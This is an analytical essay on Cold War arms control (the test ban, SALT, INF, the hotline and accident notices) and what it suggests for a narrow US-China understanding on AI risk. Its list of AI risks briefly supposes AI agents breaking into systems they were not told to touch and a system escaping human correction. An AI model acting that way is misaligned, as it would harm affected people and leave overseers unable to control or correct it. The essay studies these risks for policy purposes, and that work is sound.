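# Arms control between rival powers and the prospects for a narrow US-China understanding on AI risk

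## What is arms control between rivals, and what would a narrow AI understanding be?

Arms control is cooperation between possible enemies to make war less likely, less destructive or less costly to prepare for. The United States and the Soviet Union made many arms control agreements during the Cold War, while each was planning for war with the other. Researchers and officials now ask whether the United States and China, the two leading powers in artificial intelligence, could cooperate in a similar way on the dangers of AI. Proposals range from a treaty that would halt work on the most capable systems to a narrow understanding that would address one danger and leave the rest of the rivalry alone.

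The usual definition of arms control comes from *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), by the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin. Michael Krepon called it the most widely used one when he reprinted it in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009). Schelling and Halperin wrote that a country's military relation with potential enemies "is not one of pure conflict and opposition", because enemies share an interest in avoiding a war neither wants, holding down the costs and risks of the arms competition, and limiting the violence if war comes.

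Arms control does not require fewer weapons. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, an essay first printed in 1960, Schelling (2005) argued that it was an open question whether Washington should negotiate with its enemies for more arms, fewer arms or different ones. If both sides protect their missiles well enough to survive a surprise attack, neither has much reason to shoot first in a crisis, but that protection could cost more money than it saves. Donald Brennan, who edited another collection on the subject in 1961, proposed that a measure should remove more danger than it adds, a useful test that Krepon also reprinted.

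Arms control depends on hostile states having common interests even in military policy. The political scientist Robert Jervis, in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, called this the fundamental postulate of arms control. He also considered the objection that if wars come mainly from aggressive states, and only sometimes from mutual fear, rivals have less to agree on. Jervis observed that arms control made the most progress when the Soviet system was liberalising under Gorbachev, which makes the Cold War a less convincing model for two powers whose rivalry is not fading. This does not refute the postulate, since even in the Second World War the powers fighting in Europe largely refrained from using poison gas against each other's armies.

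### Four kinds of agreement, and two distinctions

Arms control agreements can be sorted by what they ask of the parties.

- Limits on forces cap what a state may own. New START, the US-Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads.
- Rules of conduct cover what forces do when they meet, as in the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972.
- Communication links let governments reach each other quickly. The Washington-Moscow hotline of 1963 is the standard case.
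- Declarations of principle state a shared view and little else. Reagan and Gorbachev made one in Geneva in 1985, when they said jointly that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought.

Rules of conduct and communication links are often called confidence-building measures because they lower the chance that one side misreads the other. They do not limit either side's forces.

Whether an agreement is informal is separate from whether it is narrow, though people often treat the two as the same. A formal agreement binds the parties in law, while an informal one rests on a statement, parallel announcements or a spoken assurance. A narrow agreement covers one risk or one procedure, while a broad one tries to govern a large part of the competition. The Basic Principles that Nixon and Brezhnev signed in Moscow in 1972 covered the whole conduct of US-Soviet relations and had no binding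 force, so they were broad and informal. In 1960, Schelling described a narrow, informal arrangement in which patrolling bombers stayed behind certain lines. As far as he knew, the two air forces had communicated the rule only by keeping to it.

Some recent AI proposals are very broad and formal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would ban training above a set threshold and monitor the production and use of chips. By contrast, the communication channel for serious AI incidents that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026 is narrow and not based on a treaty.

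In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre think that whether an agreement is legally binding has had little effect on whether it succeeds. States broke binding rules on poison gas in the First World War, while the Missile Technology Control Regime, a non-binding arrangement on missile exports, has had some success. Lamberth and Scharre think success depends mostly on reciprocity, the expectation that the other side will answer a violation in kind. They cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, in which violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other. The study is good evidence about the laws of war but weaker evidence about peacetime understandings on technology, for which Lamberth and Scharre have a handful of examples and no count of failures.

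Narrow measures can also be harder to agree on. Schelling noted that a single measure, cut down far enough to analyse properly, may favour one side too heavily to be negotiable, whereas the biases in a package tend to cancel out. The case for small steps is that they are safer to try. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) argues that splitting one large transaction into a series of small ones lets each side see whether the other has cooperated, and keeps the loss small if it has not.

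An understanding that is both narrow and informal also needs a clear limit. Schelling expected a halt to all nuclear tests to last longer than a halt to some of them, because without a text to consult, each side has to recognise the limit from the other's behaviour. Lamberth and Scharre also find that armies have generally complied better with complete bans than with rules that allow some uses. The detailed US-Soviet treaties are a partial exception, helped by having only two parties and by applying in peacetime. This limits which AI risks an understanding could cover. It could fairly clearly forbid letting a computer order a nuclear launch, but a ban on "dangerous models" would leave unclear which models it covered.

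### The security dilemma and two games

Rivals with common interests still fail to act on them, mainly because of the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Jervis's example is the British navy before the First World War. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a fleet that large could also seize German colonies and stop German trade. Germany therefore had reason to want its own ships even if it didn't think Britain had bad intentions. Similarly, a government that speeds up military AI work as a precaution can give its rival a reason to do the same.

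How hard the problem is to solve depends on which outcome each side most prefers. Two simple games from game theory illustrate this. In the tables below, each side either complies with an agreement or cheats. The numbers rank the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with A's ranking first in each cell.

Prisoner's dilemma:

| | B complies | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| A complies | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A cheats | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

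Coordination game (Jervis uses Rousseau's story of the stag hunt):

| | B complies | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| A complies | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A cheats | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, so both cheat and receive a payoff of 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would each receive if both complied. In a coordination game such as the stag hunt, each side wants to comply if the other does. The hunters all prefer sharing a stag to catching rabbits alone, but a hunter who expects the others to run after a rabbit will run first. Mutual compliance and mutual cheating are both stable in this game, and which one occurs depends on what each side expects the other to do.

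The difference between the two games matters for verification, the gathering and judging of evidence on whether a party keeps an agreement. Let *p* be A's estimate of the chance that B complies, and treat the ranks as if they measured value. In the coordination game, complying is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) to A and cheating is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so complying is better when *p* is above one half. If complying while B cheats were a disaster for A, worth −5 instead of 1, *p* would have to be above seven eighths. In the prisoner's dilemma, cheating is better by one point at every value of *p*, so A would gain by cheating even if it were certain that B would comply.

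In a coordination game, verification only has to reassure each side that the other will cooperate. Jervis thought inspection helps most where each side is ready to cooperate if it expects the other to, though no inspection can rule out a later change of intentions. Even willing parties will want a lot of inspection if being cheated would be ruinous. In a prisoner's dilemma, monitoring must also catch cheating early enough for the other side to respond and take away the gain. Repetition can then sustain cooperation, since a state that cheats today risks losing the benefits of many later rounds, but only if the cheating is detected. Stein (1982), in *Coordination and collaboration*, similarly distinguished arrangements in which states only need to avoid an outcome they all dislike from those in which each is tempted to cheat. Conventions can sustain the first kind unaided, while the second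 needs monitoring and some means of securing compliance.

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) estimates the temptation to cheat on a mutual pause in AI development. In Gan's model, a pause can last only while each country's gain from it at least covers the cost of monitoring the other closely enough to make secret progress unattractive. A follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. If the follower has the leader's computing power, it needs 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The exact figures should not carry much weight, because Gan assumed the national payoffs, calls the calibration illustrative, and leaves out the danger that inspectors learn things a rival could exploit. The model's conclusion that a greater temptation to cheat requires more monitoring still seems sound. *International Security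 Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) makes the related argument that the most stable agreement is the one that gives the first defector the smallest gain in its chance of winning the race.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose to race towards superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) or to pause, with racing assumed to carry a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. The outcome depends largely on how bad each government thinks an uncontrolled system would be, compared with the benefit of winning safely. If both rate the harm low and have similar capabilities, racing is the only stable outcome. If they rate it higher, the situation can become a coordination game, and if they rate it higher still, each state pauses whatever the other does. Roussel and colleagues believe the perceived harm is rising,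 but much of their evidence consists of open letters and opinion polls, which are weak guides to what leaders in Washington or Beijing think.

Whether rivals face a coordination problem or a prisoner's dilemma also depends on the subject of the agreement. Keeping an emergency phone line working is close to a coordination problem, because neither side gains much by leaving a call unanswered, although either could lie on the line. A cap on training the best models looks more like a prisoner's dilemma, at least to a government that thinks a lead of a few months could be decisive.

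### The AI risks under discussion

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the systems the term covers keep changing. Five risks come up repeatedly in discussions of what Washington and Beijing might agree on.

- AI in nuclear command: software that helps to read warning data or advise leaders could pass on a false alarm, or cut the time people have to question one.
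- Autonomous weapons: weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision could hit the wrong target or start a clash that nobody ordered.
- Misuse by non-state groups: terrorists or criminals could use capable models for attacks that were previously beyond their skill.
- Agents acting outside their instructions: AI systems that carry out tasks on their own over computer networks could break into or damage systems that nobody told them to touch.
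- Loss of control: a very capable system could pursue aims at odds with human interests in ways that people can no longer stop or correct.

Cold War experience applies only partly to AI. At a February 2026 roundtable of more than 60 specialists, summarised in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), participants noted that governments built and tightly controlled nuclear weapons, whereas private companies drive AI research for commercial ends. The consequences of advanced AI are also less well understood than those of a nuclear explosion. The report favours small confidence-building steps over trying to copy the nuclear non-proliferation system. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, also suggested starting with narrow military matters such as autonomous weapons, though he thought even that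 unlikely at the time.

One difference may make agreement easier. Roussel and colleagues treat loss of control as a harm to both the developer and its rival. A government that believed this would have a self-interested reason to care about its rival's safety practices.

### What it would mean for an understanding to hold

The question is whether the United States and China could reach a narrow understanding on an AI risk, and whether it could hold without a treaty or an international body to support it. An understanding holds if the parties comply with it, keep using it in a crisis, and maintain it after a change of leaders.

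Compliance need not be perfect. Lamberth and Scharre point out that even the Chemical Weapons Convention has had violators, and that partly successful agreements can still do good. The test includes crises because many of these arrangements are meant for them, and a hotline has failed if people answer it only in quiet years. It includes a change of leaders because, as Jervis argues, decision makers who sincerely want to keep the peace still cannot bind their successors.

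The nuclear test moratorium shows how an informal agreement can meet part of this standard. Neither side had the right to inspect the other, but Schelling judged in 1960 that both were probably complying, except perhaps for the most easily disguised tests, and he wondered in print whether the arrangement might continue. It lasted through the change from Eisenhower to Kennedy in January 1961. That September, during the Berlin crisis, the Soviet Union resumed testing.

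## How did the United States and the Soviet Union keep reaching agreements while hostile?

After the moratorium collapsed in September 1961, the two powers together tested more than 200 weapons by the end of 1962. In October 1962, Soviet missiles in Cuba brought them close to nuclear war. Yet in August 1963 they signed, with Britain, a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground. In 1972, during the Vietnam War, they limited their missiles and missile defences. In 1987 they agreed to scrap a whole class of missiles, four years after the Soviet Union walked out of talks on it.

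### The Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963

Both governments had reasons to want a test ban. They and Britain had carried out 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958, and the public had grown alarmed about radioactive fallout. The National Security Archive (2003), which published 65 declassified American documents on the negotiations, also stresses Kennedy's worry that nuclear weapons would spread, above all to China. In March 1963 he said that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Moscow particularly feared a nuclear-armed West Germany.

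The obstacle was inspection. Washington doubted that instruments alone could tell an underground test from an earthquake, so it wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites. It first asked for about 20 visits a year, then came down to eight or ten, and Kennedy would have considered five or six. Khrushchev offered at most two or three, and sometimes none. He wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

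The missile crisis made both leaders want to try again, and they said so in the letters that ended it. They still disagreed about inspection, and an informal conversation made the disagreement worse. In December 1962 Khrushchev accepted what he took to be an American offer of two to four inspections a year. The American negotiator, Arthur Dean, insisted that he had said eight to ten, in talks held without an interpreter. According to the *Summary of Print Volume VII*, from the State Department's Office of the Historian, Soviet negotiators kept citing the lower figure even after Kennedy had corrected it.

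A narrower treaty avoided the dispute over inspections. Secret messages between Kennedy, Khrushchev and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, followed by a conciliatory speech by Kennedy in June 1963, led to talks in Moscow. When the talks opened on 15 July, Khrushchev ruled out inspections, and the negotiators turned to an American and British draft that banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that leaving out underground tests removed the need for the inspections that worried the Kremlin. The Soviet side stopped insisting on an accompanying non-aggression pact, and the Americans gave up a clause on peaceful nuclear explosions in return for a right to withdraw. The text was ready in 12 days.

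That draft dated from August 1962, two months before the missile crisis, and Washington had floated the idea as early as 1959, so the crisis did not supply the terms. But it probably helped change Khrushchev's mind about them. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that failure in Cuba persuaded Khrushchev that confrontation was no longer worth pursuing. Cameron also follows the historian Marc Trachtenberg in treating the treaty as part of an unwritten settlement over Germany. The ban helped keep West Germany non-nuclear, because a country that could not test in the atmosphere would find it much harder to build a bomb. West Germany also had less reason to want a bomb if Moscow left West Berlin alone.

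China gave both sides another reason to agree to the test ban. The American envoy, Averell Harriman, believed that Khrushchev wanted to isolate Beijing as the country that refused to cooperate. *Arms Control as Wedge Strategy* examines how arms limitation deals divide alliances. The test ban deepened the split between Moscow and Beijing, but it did not stop China from building a nuclear bomb, which it tested in October 1964.

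### SALT I and the ABM Treaty, 1972

By 1969 the Soviet Union was building long-range missiles fast enough to catch up with the United States, and it was arming North Vietnam in its war against the Americans. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened that November. Washington wanted to halt the Soviet build-up, while Moscow wanted to limit American anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, which would shoot down incoming missiles, and to gain the standing that came with negotiating as an equal.

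A country that could strike first and then shoot down the few missiles its enemy had left might be tempted to do so in a crisis, and the enemy, expecting this, might want to fire early. Limits on defence can reduce this danger, because if neither country has a national missile defence, both stay open to retaliation and neither gains by striking first.

Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger practised linkage, which means making progress on one issue depend on the other side's behaviour on another. The Office of the Historian's *Preface* to its documents on the period lists Vietnam, the Middle East, South Asia and trade among the issues that Nixon tied to better relations with Moscow. He also improved relations with China to put pressure on the Soviet Union. At first he and Kissinger meant to use the prospect of nuclear talks to get Soviet help in bringing North Vietnam to terms, but they got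 very little. By late 1970 Nixon had no progress to show on Vietnam or China. In Cameron's account, he needed a success somewhere, so he sped up the arms talks without waiting for progress on Vietnam.

Linking one weapons issue to another worked better than linking arms control to Vietnam. The Soviet Union wanted a treaty on anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, and the United States would not sign one without some limit on offensive missiles. On 20 May 1971 the two governments announced that they would deal with both together, a bargain Kissinger had negotiated privately with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Each government could grant what the other wanted on weapons, but it was doubtful that the Soviet Union could get North Vietnam to cooperate.

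In the spring of 1972 the Vietnam War nearly wrecked the arms agreement. North Vietnam launched a large offensive with Soviet arms, and on 8 May Nixon announced the mining of Haiphong and the country's other harbours, which Soviet supply ships used. Henry A. Kissinger's *Foreword to Soviet-American Relations* describes the mining as a threat to everything the private channel was meant to build. The chapter on those weeks in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1969–1976, Volume XIV, Soviet Union* is titled "Summit in the Balance". Brezhnev still received Nixon in Moscow two weeks after the announcement, and on 26 May they signed the ABM Treaty and a five-year Interim Agreement on offensive missiles.

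This time the Soviet leaders chose not to link arms control to other disputes. Nixon had visited Beijing in February, so cancelling the summit would have left him closer to China than to them. They would also have lost the ABM limits they had sought from the start. Historians have far fewer Soviet documents than American ones, so these motives are inferred from what the leaders stood to lose.

The Interim Agreement let the Soviet Union keep about 650 more missile launchers than the United States. Washington could accept this because the count excluded bombers and the number of warheads on each missile, and the United States was ahead in both.

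### The walkout of 1983 and the INF Treaty, 1987

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach all of Western Europe. NATO replied in 1979 with its dual-track decision to station 572 new American missiles in Europe from 1983 and meanwhile offer talks on such weapons. In November 1981 Reagan proposed that neither side should have any of these missiles. The Soviet Union already had hundreds and NATO had not yet deployed its new ones, so many observers assumed he meant the proposal to fail.

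By the autumn of 1983 relations were as bad as at any time since the Cuban missile crisis. In September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board. In November NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Some Soviet officials may have thought the exercise was cover for a real attack, though historians still dispute how serious the alarm was. On 22 November the West German parliament voted to accept the new missiles, and the next day the Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks in Geneva. Moscow said it would not return unless NATO reversed the deployment. In December it also let the parallel talks on strategic weapons lapse.

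On 8 January 1985, the American and Soviet foreign ministers, George Shultz and Andrei Gromyko, agreed in Geneva to open new negotiations. The Soviet boycott of arms talks had not stopped the deployment of American missiles in Western Europe, and Reagan had just won a second term. Moscow also wanted to restrain the Strategic Defense Initiative, his research programme on missile defence in space, and could not do so by staying away. Cameron thinks that antinuclear protests in the United States and Western Europe played a part in the White House's move towards talks. Gorbachev's rise to power does not explain the Soviet return, because he became leader only on 11 March, the day before the new talks opened.

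Gorbachev helps to explain how the two sides reached agreement on intermediate-range missiles. In January 1985 they had agreed to negotiate on these missiles together with strategic weapons and weapons in space. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev came close to agreeing on very deep cuts, but failed because Reagan would not accept Gorbachev's limits on the US missile defence programme. On 28 February 1987 Gorbachev offered to settle the intermediate-range missiles separately. He and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty that December. It was close to Reagan's 1981 proposal, but also covered missiles of somewhat shorter range. By mid-1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles, of which 1,846 were Soviet and 846 American.

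The limits in the four agreements were as follows.

| Agreement | Limit | Left free |
|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | No nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water | Underground tests |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Two missile defence sites each, later one each | Research on new kinds of defence |
| Interim Agreement (SALT I), 1972 | Land-based launchers: 1,054 American, 1,618 Soviet. Submarine launchers: 656 American, 740 Soviet, rising to 710 and 950 if older launchers went | Warheads per missile, accuracy, bombers |
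| INF Treaty, 1987 | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Missiles on ships and aircraft, and all longer-range missiles |

(Cameron gives 1,056 for the American land-based launchers, but the usual figure is 1,054.)

### Which explanations fit the cases

The idea that fear after a near miss produces agreements fits the test ban but few other cases. In Cameron's account, a rough balance of terror had made people less afraid of a superpower clash by the late 1960s, yet SALT still followed. The scare of November 1983 came just before a walkout from arms talks, and more than a year passed before the two sides agreed to talk again. Fear can bring leaders back to negotiations, as it did in late 1962, but they still have to find terms both can accept.

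The two sides were clearly at rough parity only in 1972. The Soviet Union rejected President Johnson's first proposals to limit missiles in the 1960s, when it was behind, and became interested as it caught up. But in 1963 the United States was still well ahead, and in 1987 the Soviet Union had more than twice as many missiles to destroy. Parity seems to matter most when the sides have to agree on how many weapons each may keep. A ban on a specific action by either side avoids that question. This is encouraging for a US-China understanding on AI, because the two countries' capabilities are unequal and there is no agreed way to measure them.

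Saving money was a motive for SALT, mostly because of Congress. Johnson had first suggested ABM limits partly to avoid an expensive race to build missile defences, and the Senate came within one vote of denying Nixon the money for his ABM system. But the test ban made testing more expensive by moving it underground, and after SALT the United States went ahead with a new land-based missile, a new submarine missile and a new bomber. Gorbachev probably had the strongest economic motive of any of these leaders, but the INF Treaty covered only a small part of his arsenal and could save him little directly.

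The scope of the agreements depended a good deal on what satellites and other remote sensors could detect. Instruments outside Soviet territory could detect an explosion in the atmosphere, and satellite images could show how many missile silos and submarines there were, but not how many warheads a missile carried. The INF Treaty went further by providing for on-site inspections. However, better sensors do not explain why Moscow left the talks in 1983 and returned in 1985.

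Back channels helped in 1963 and 1971 but failed in 1982. In July of that year, the American negotiator Paul Nitze and his Soviet counterpart, Yuli Kvitsinsky, worked out a compromise on intermediate-range missiles during a walk in the woods near Geneva, but both governments rejected it. Private talks let leaders who already want a deal explore it without committing themselves in public, and in 1982 the leaders did not want one enough.

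In all four episodes, a government gave up a condition it had attached to agreement. Khrushchev dropped his demand for a non-aggression pact. Nixon stopped making the arms talks wait for Soviet help on Vietnam, and Brezhnev did not make the summit depend on the mines in Haiphong. The Soviet Union returned to Geneva without the withdrawal it had demanded, and Gorbachev stopped tying an agreement on intermediate-range missiles to one on space weapons. The treaties also left out the issues the two sides could not settle.

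Broader proposals had been less successful. *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), by Henry A. Kissinger and the political scientist Graham Allison, describes the American plan of 1946 to hand all atomic weapons to an international authority, which the Soviet Union rejected outright. The record therefore gives some support to starting with a narrow understanding on AI. That support is limited because all four episodes ended in an agreement or new talks, so they cannot show how often rivals dropped conditions, narrowed the subject and still failed.

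### Arms control as competition

The two sides could still compete in whatever the treaties left out, and some historians think Washington planned it that way. Maurer argues in *Competitive Arms Control* that a central purpose of the talks for American leaders was to steer nuclear competition towards areas of American advantage. Cameron, who also wrote *The Double Game*, a history of American missile defence and the start of SALT, argues that Nixon's combination of agreements and new weapons had a similar result, capping Soviet missile numbers and moving the race towards technology, a traditional American strength. The administration expected the United States to have about 3,200 independently targeted warheads, several to a missile, when the Interim Agreement expired in 1977.

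The best evidence comes from the Nixon administration's internal argument over ABM systems, which Maurer (2018) traces in *The Purposes of Arms Control*. The defence secretary, Melvin Laird, and his deputy, David Packard, believed that American electronics and computing would eventually produce far better defences than the Soviet Union could build. In March 1969 Laird proposed Safeguard, a system with a dozen sites. That August the Senate split 50–50 over the first phase, and the vice president's casting vote saved it. Laird and Packard concluded that Congress would not soon pay for more than two sites, so they backed a treaty that would hold the Soviet Union to the same limit.

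The State Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wanted low limits on missile defences too, because they thought these were dangerous whichever country had them. In April 1970 the United States proposed limiting each country to one or two sites, and the Soviet delegation immediately agreed in principle. When Congress then seemed more willing to pay for additional sites, the Defense Department began to insist on four American sites for every Soviet one. The American delegates later reduced the demand to two for one. Nixon and Kissinger eventually decided that Moscow would accept only equal numbers.

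Two groups in Washington supported the same treaty for nearly opposite reasons. Those who wanted stability got strict limits immediately, while those who wanted an advantage got permission to continue research, a site on which to gain experience, and a clause that let either side withdraw if its "supreme interests" were at stake. According to Maurer, the second group saw the treaty as a way to hold off Soviet defences until the United States could deploy better ones.

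*Negotiating from Weakness, 1969–1975*, a chapter in a biography of Nitze, gives competition less weight. It holds that Nixon and Kissinger wanted an accord as part of détente, the easing of tension with Moscow, and that the details mattered much less. A memo Kissinger wrote in May 1969 fits both accounts, since he hoped for an agreement that would preserve "'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best". It is also hard to infer motives from arguments made inside a government. Nixon needed the Pentagon and conservative senators to support SALT, and the obvious way to win them over was to tell them that the United States would come out ahead. The competitive account seems right about Laird and Packard, but it probably explains only part of what Nixon was doing.

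Washington did not always compete well, either. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, a working paper on SALT, refers in its subtitle to "the MIRV-Mistake". MIRVs are independently targeted warheads, which the agreement left unlimited. The Soviet Union later put them on its own missiles, which were larger and could carry more. Schelling complained in 1985 that arms control had gone wrong because it counted weapons and neglected technology of this kind, which could make a surprise attack more feasible. Cameron replies that the new weapons reassured allies such as West Germany, who might otherwise have wanted nuclear weapons of their own.

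If arms control was partly a form of rivalry, hostility is less of an obstacle to agreement than it first appears. To sign, a government must expect to be better off, but it does not have to trust its rival. The two sides can expect different benefits, or expect them at different times. But such governments will not accept limits in areas where they hope to win, and they will keep an agreement only while they still expect to benefit. The United States, for example, withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002 under the treaty's withdrawal clause.

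A US-China understanding on AI would probably have the same gap. Kissinger and Allison claim that no great power has ever given up developing a technology that it feared a competitor might use to threaten its survival, and these four agreements are consistent with that claim. The two governments are therefore more likely to accept rules about particular uses or accidents than limits on their best models.

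### Selling a deal at home

An American president who signs a treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate. In *The Ratification Premium*, Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018) use a game-theoretic model to try to explain why hawks seem to get those votes more easily than doves. The model has three main players: the president, a senator with expert knowledge of defence, and the senator whose vote decides the outcome. The president and the expert know whether the rival will keep the treaty, but the deciding senator does not.

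In the model, each player judges a level of military effort *m*, given the rival's effort *f*, by this formula:

U = (1 − *m*) + *g* × *m* / (*m* + *f*)

The first term is what the country has left for civilian purposes. The second is its share of some international good, such as influence or territory, which grows with its military effort relative to the rival's. The weight *g* measures how much the player cares about that share, so hawks have a high *g*.

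Suppose, to use invented numbers, that both countries spend a quarter of their resources on the military. A senator with a *g* of 1 is content with that level. A president with a *g* of 0.49 would rather spend a tenth, even if the rival cuts nothing. When that president signs a treaty, the senator cannot tell whether the rival is trustworthy or the president simply wanted the cuts, a doubt that would not arise if a hawk had signed.

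A dovish president can solve the problem by winning over the expert, who is usually more hawkish than other senators. This typically means agreeing to more military spending in an area that the treaty does not cover. Other senators can still learn something from the expert's endorsement, even when they know about the concession, because the expert would demand a larger one to endorse an unsafe treaty. Kreps and her co-authors call the extra cost of these concessions a ratification premium.

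They tested the idea on two pairs of treaties, each with one Republican and one Democratic president. Nixon had little trouble with SALT I, whereas Carter came close to winning support for SALT II by raising defence spending, until a series of crises made the concessions he needed to offer too great. George W. Bush won approval for his 2002 treaty with Russia without a vote against it. Obama got New START through by 71 votes to 26 after agreeing to a major modernisation of the nuclear arsenal. These cases fit the theory, but four treaties cannot prove it, and the treaties in each pair differed in their terms and in the state of relations between the two countries.

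Kreps and colleagues also list 15 major arms control treaties since 1945. The Senate eventually approved all nine that Republican presidents signed and four of the six that Democrats signed, but with so few cases the difference is not statistically significant. It approved the ABM Treaty by 88 to 2 and the INF Treaty by 93 to 5. It approved Kennedy's test ban by 80 to 19, after the Joint Chiefs of Staff had obtained promises of continued testing and better monitoring. Those promises look like a premium, although the model does not include the military. Doves can therefore get treaties approved, but other weapons may offset part of the saving in arms.

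The Soviet Union had no such vote. In *To Agree or Not to Agree*, Goldfien (2025) argues that a leader who does not answer to voters has less need of a hawk's credibility, so the leader's willingness to cooperate matters most. On this theory, a hawk in a democracy and a dove in an autocracy make the most promising pair. Goldfien supports it with the cases of Reagan and Gorbachev in the 1980s and Israel's Menachem Begin and Egypt's Anwar Sadat in the 1970s. Both ended in better relations, so they do not show how often such pairs fail. The theory also concerns a general improvement in relations, which the agreements of 1963 and 1972 did not require. Khrushchev is hard to classify as a dove, since he had put missiles in Cuba less than a year before he accepted the test ban.

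If Goldfien is right, an AI understanding would depend more on whether the Chinese leader wants one than on whether he can defend it to the public. In the United States, the model predicts that treaties become harder to ratify as the parties move further apart, especially for Democratic presidents. Among Republican senators who voted, 76 percent supported the test ban in 1963 and 32 percent supported New START in 2010. Kreps and colleagues expect presidents in this position to use executive agreements, which don't need a two-thirds vote, though Congress may still have to pass laws to implement them.

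## How did hotlines and rules of conduct work in practice?

US presidents could also make agreements with Moscow that didn't limit weapons or require a Senate vote. Between 1963 and 1987, the two governments set up a hotline between their leaders, promised to warn each other of nuclear accidents, agreed on how their navies should behave near each other, and opened two centres to exchange routine notices.

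### The hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis, Washington needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode the long message in which Khrushchev first offered a settlement. A tougher message arrived before the White House had answered the first. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, quotes Soviet Ambassador Dobrynin's recollection that a telegraph company's messenger collected the embassy's cables, and that the embassy could only pray he would not stop on the way to chat with a girl.

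The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in Geneva on 20 June 1963 to set up a direct link. *Hot Line Agreement (1963)* describes teleprinters at each end, a telegraph circuit running through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, and a radio circuit through Tangier in case the cable failed. Operators enciphered each message with a tape of random characters that they used only once. This was secure and did not require either side to reveal its best cipher machines to the other.

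The Moscow-Washington hotline carried written messages and had no red telephone. The American terminal was in the Pentagon, where military translators worked in shifts around the clock. Soviet sources placed theirs in the Kremlin near Khrushchev's office, according to *Moscow-Washington Hot Line Up and Running*. Each side wrote in its own language and the other translated. Text gave leaders time to consult their advisers, left an exact record, and kept an angry voice or a hurried interpreter from changing the meaning. The quarrel over Arthur Dean's offer on inspections was a recent example of how conversation could go wrong. Operators tested the line every hour with harmless passages, often from literature.

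The first serious use of the hotline came on 5 June 1967, when war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours and the Soviet premier, Aleksei Kosygin, wrote to President Johnson. They exchanged about 20 messages in six days. The most useful was probably Johnson's message on 8 June, after Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*. American carriers launched aircraft towards the ship while Soviet vessels were following the US fleet, and Johnson told Kosygin what the aircraft were for. Kosygin passed this on to Egypt.

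The link also carried threats. On 10 June, with Israeli troops advancing in Syria, Kosygin warned that the Soviet Union might take military action if Israel did not stop. Johnson replied that Israel had assured Washington it would stop, and he moved the fleet closer to Syria. The fighting ended that day. The messages helped each leader understand the other's moves, but they did not produce the ceasefire by themselves, since Israel had already taken the Golan Heights and Washington had been pressing it to stop.

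The hotline mattered less in the war of October 1973, because a fast link cannot help much when one side wants the other to be uncertain. Brezhnev used it on 23 October to complain that Israel was breaking a ceasefire. The next day he sent his most serious message, that Moscow might have to consider acting alone, through Dobrynin, who read it to Kissinger over the telephone. Washington responded by raising the alert level of its forces around the world. It did not use the hotline to explain the alert, because it wanted Moscow to notice and worry.

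The two governments kept improving the equipment. In 1971 they agreed to add satellite circuits, in talks that FAS's *Hotline* traces to a working group under the SALT delegations. In 1984 they agreed to add facsimile machines, which could send maps and charts, according to the Aerospace Corporation's *Agreement to Expand the U.S.-USSR Direct Communications Link*.

### Notices of accidents and launches

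The hotline obliged nobody to send anything. The Accidents Measures Agreement, signed on 30 September 1971, added a duty to give notice of certain events:

- an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon, if it could create a risk of nuclear war
- the detection of unidentified objects by missile warning systems, or signs of interference with those systems or their communications, again if this could create a risk of nuclear war
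- planned missile launches that would go beyond a country's own territory in the direction of the other country.

Under the 1971 US-Soviet agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war, each country had to notify the other immediately if an accident or unauthorized act might detonate a nuclear weapon, or if its missile warning systems detected unidentified objects, when such an event could create a risk of nuclear war. Each also had to give advance notice of planned missile launches that would go beyond its own territory in the other's direction. A country that lost control of a weapon had to try to make it harmless or destroy it. The parties were to use the hotline for urgent messages.

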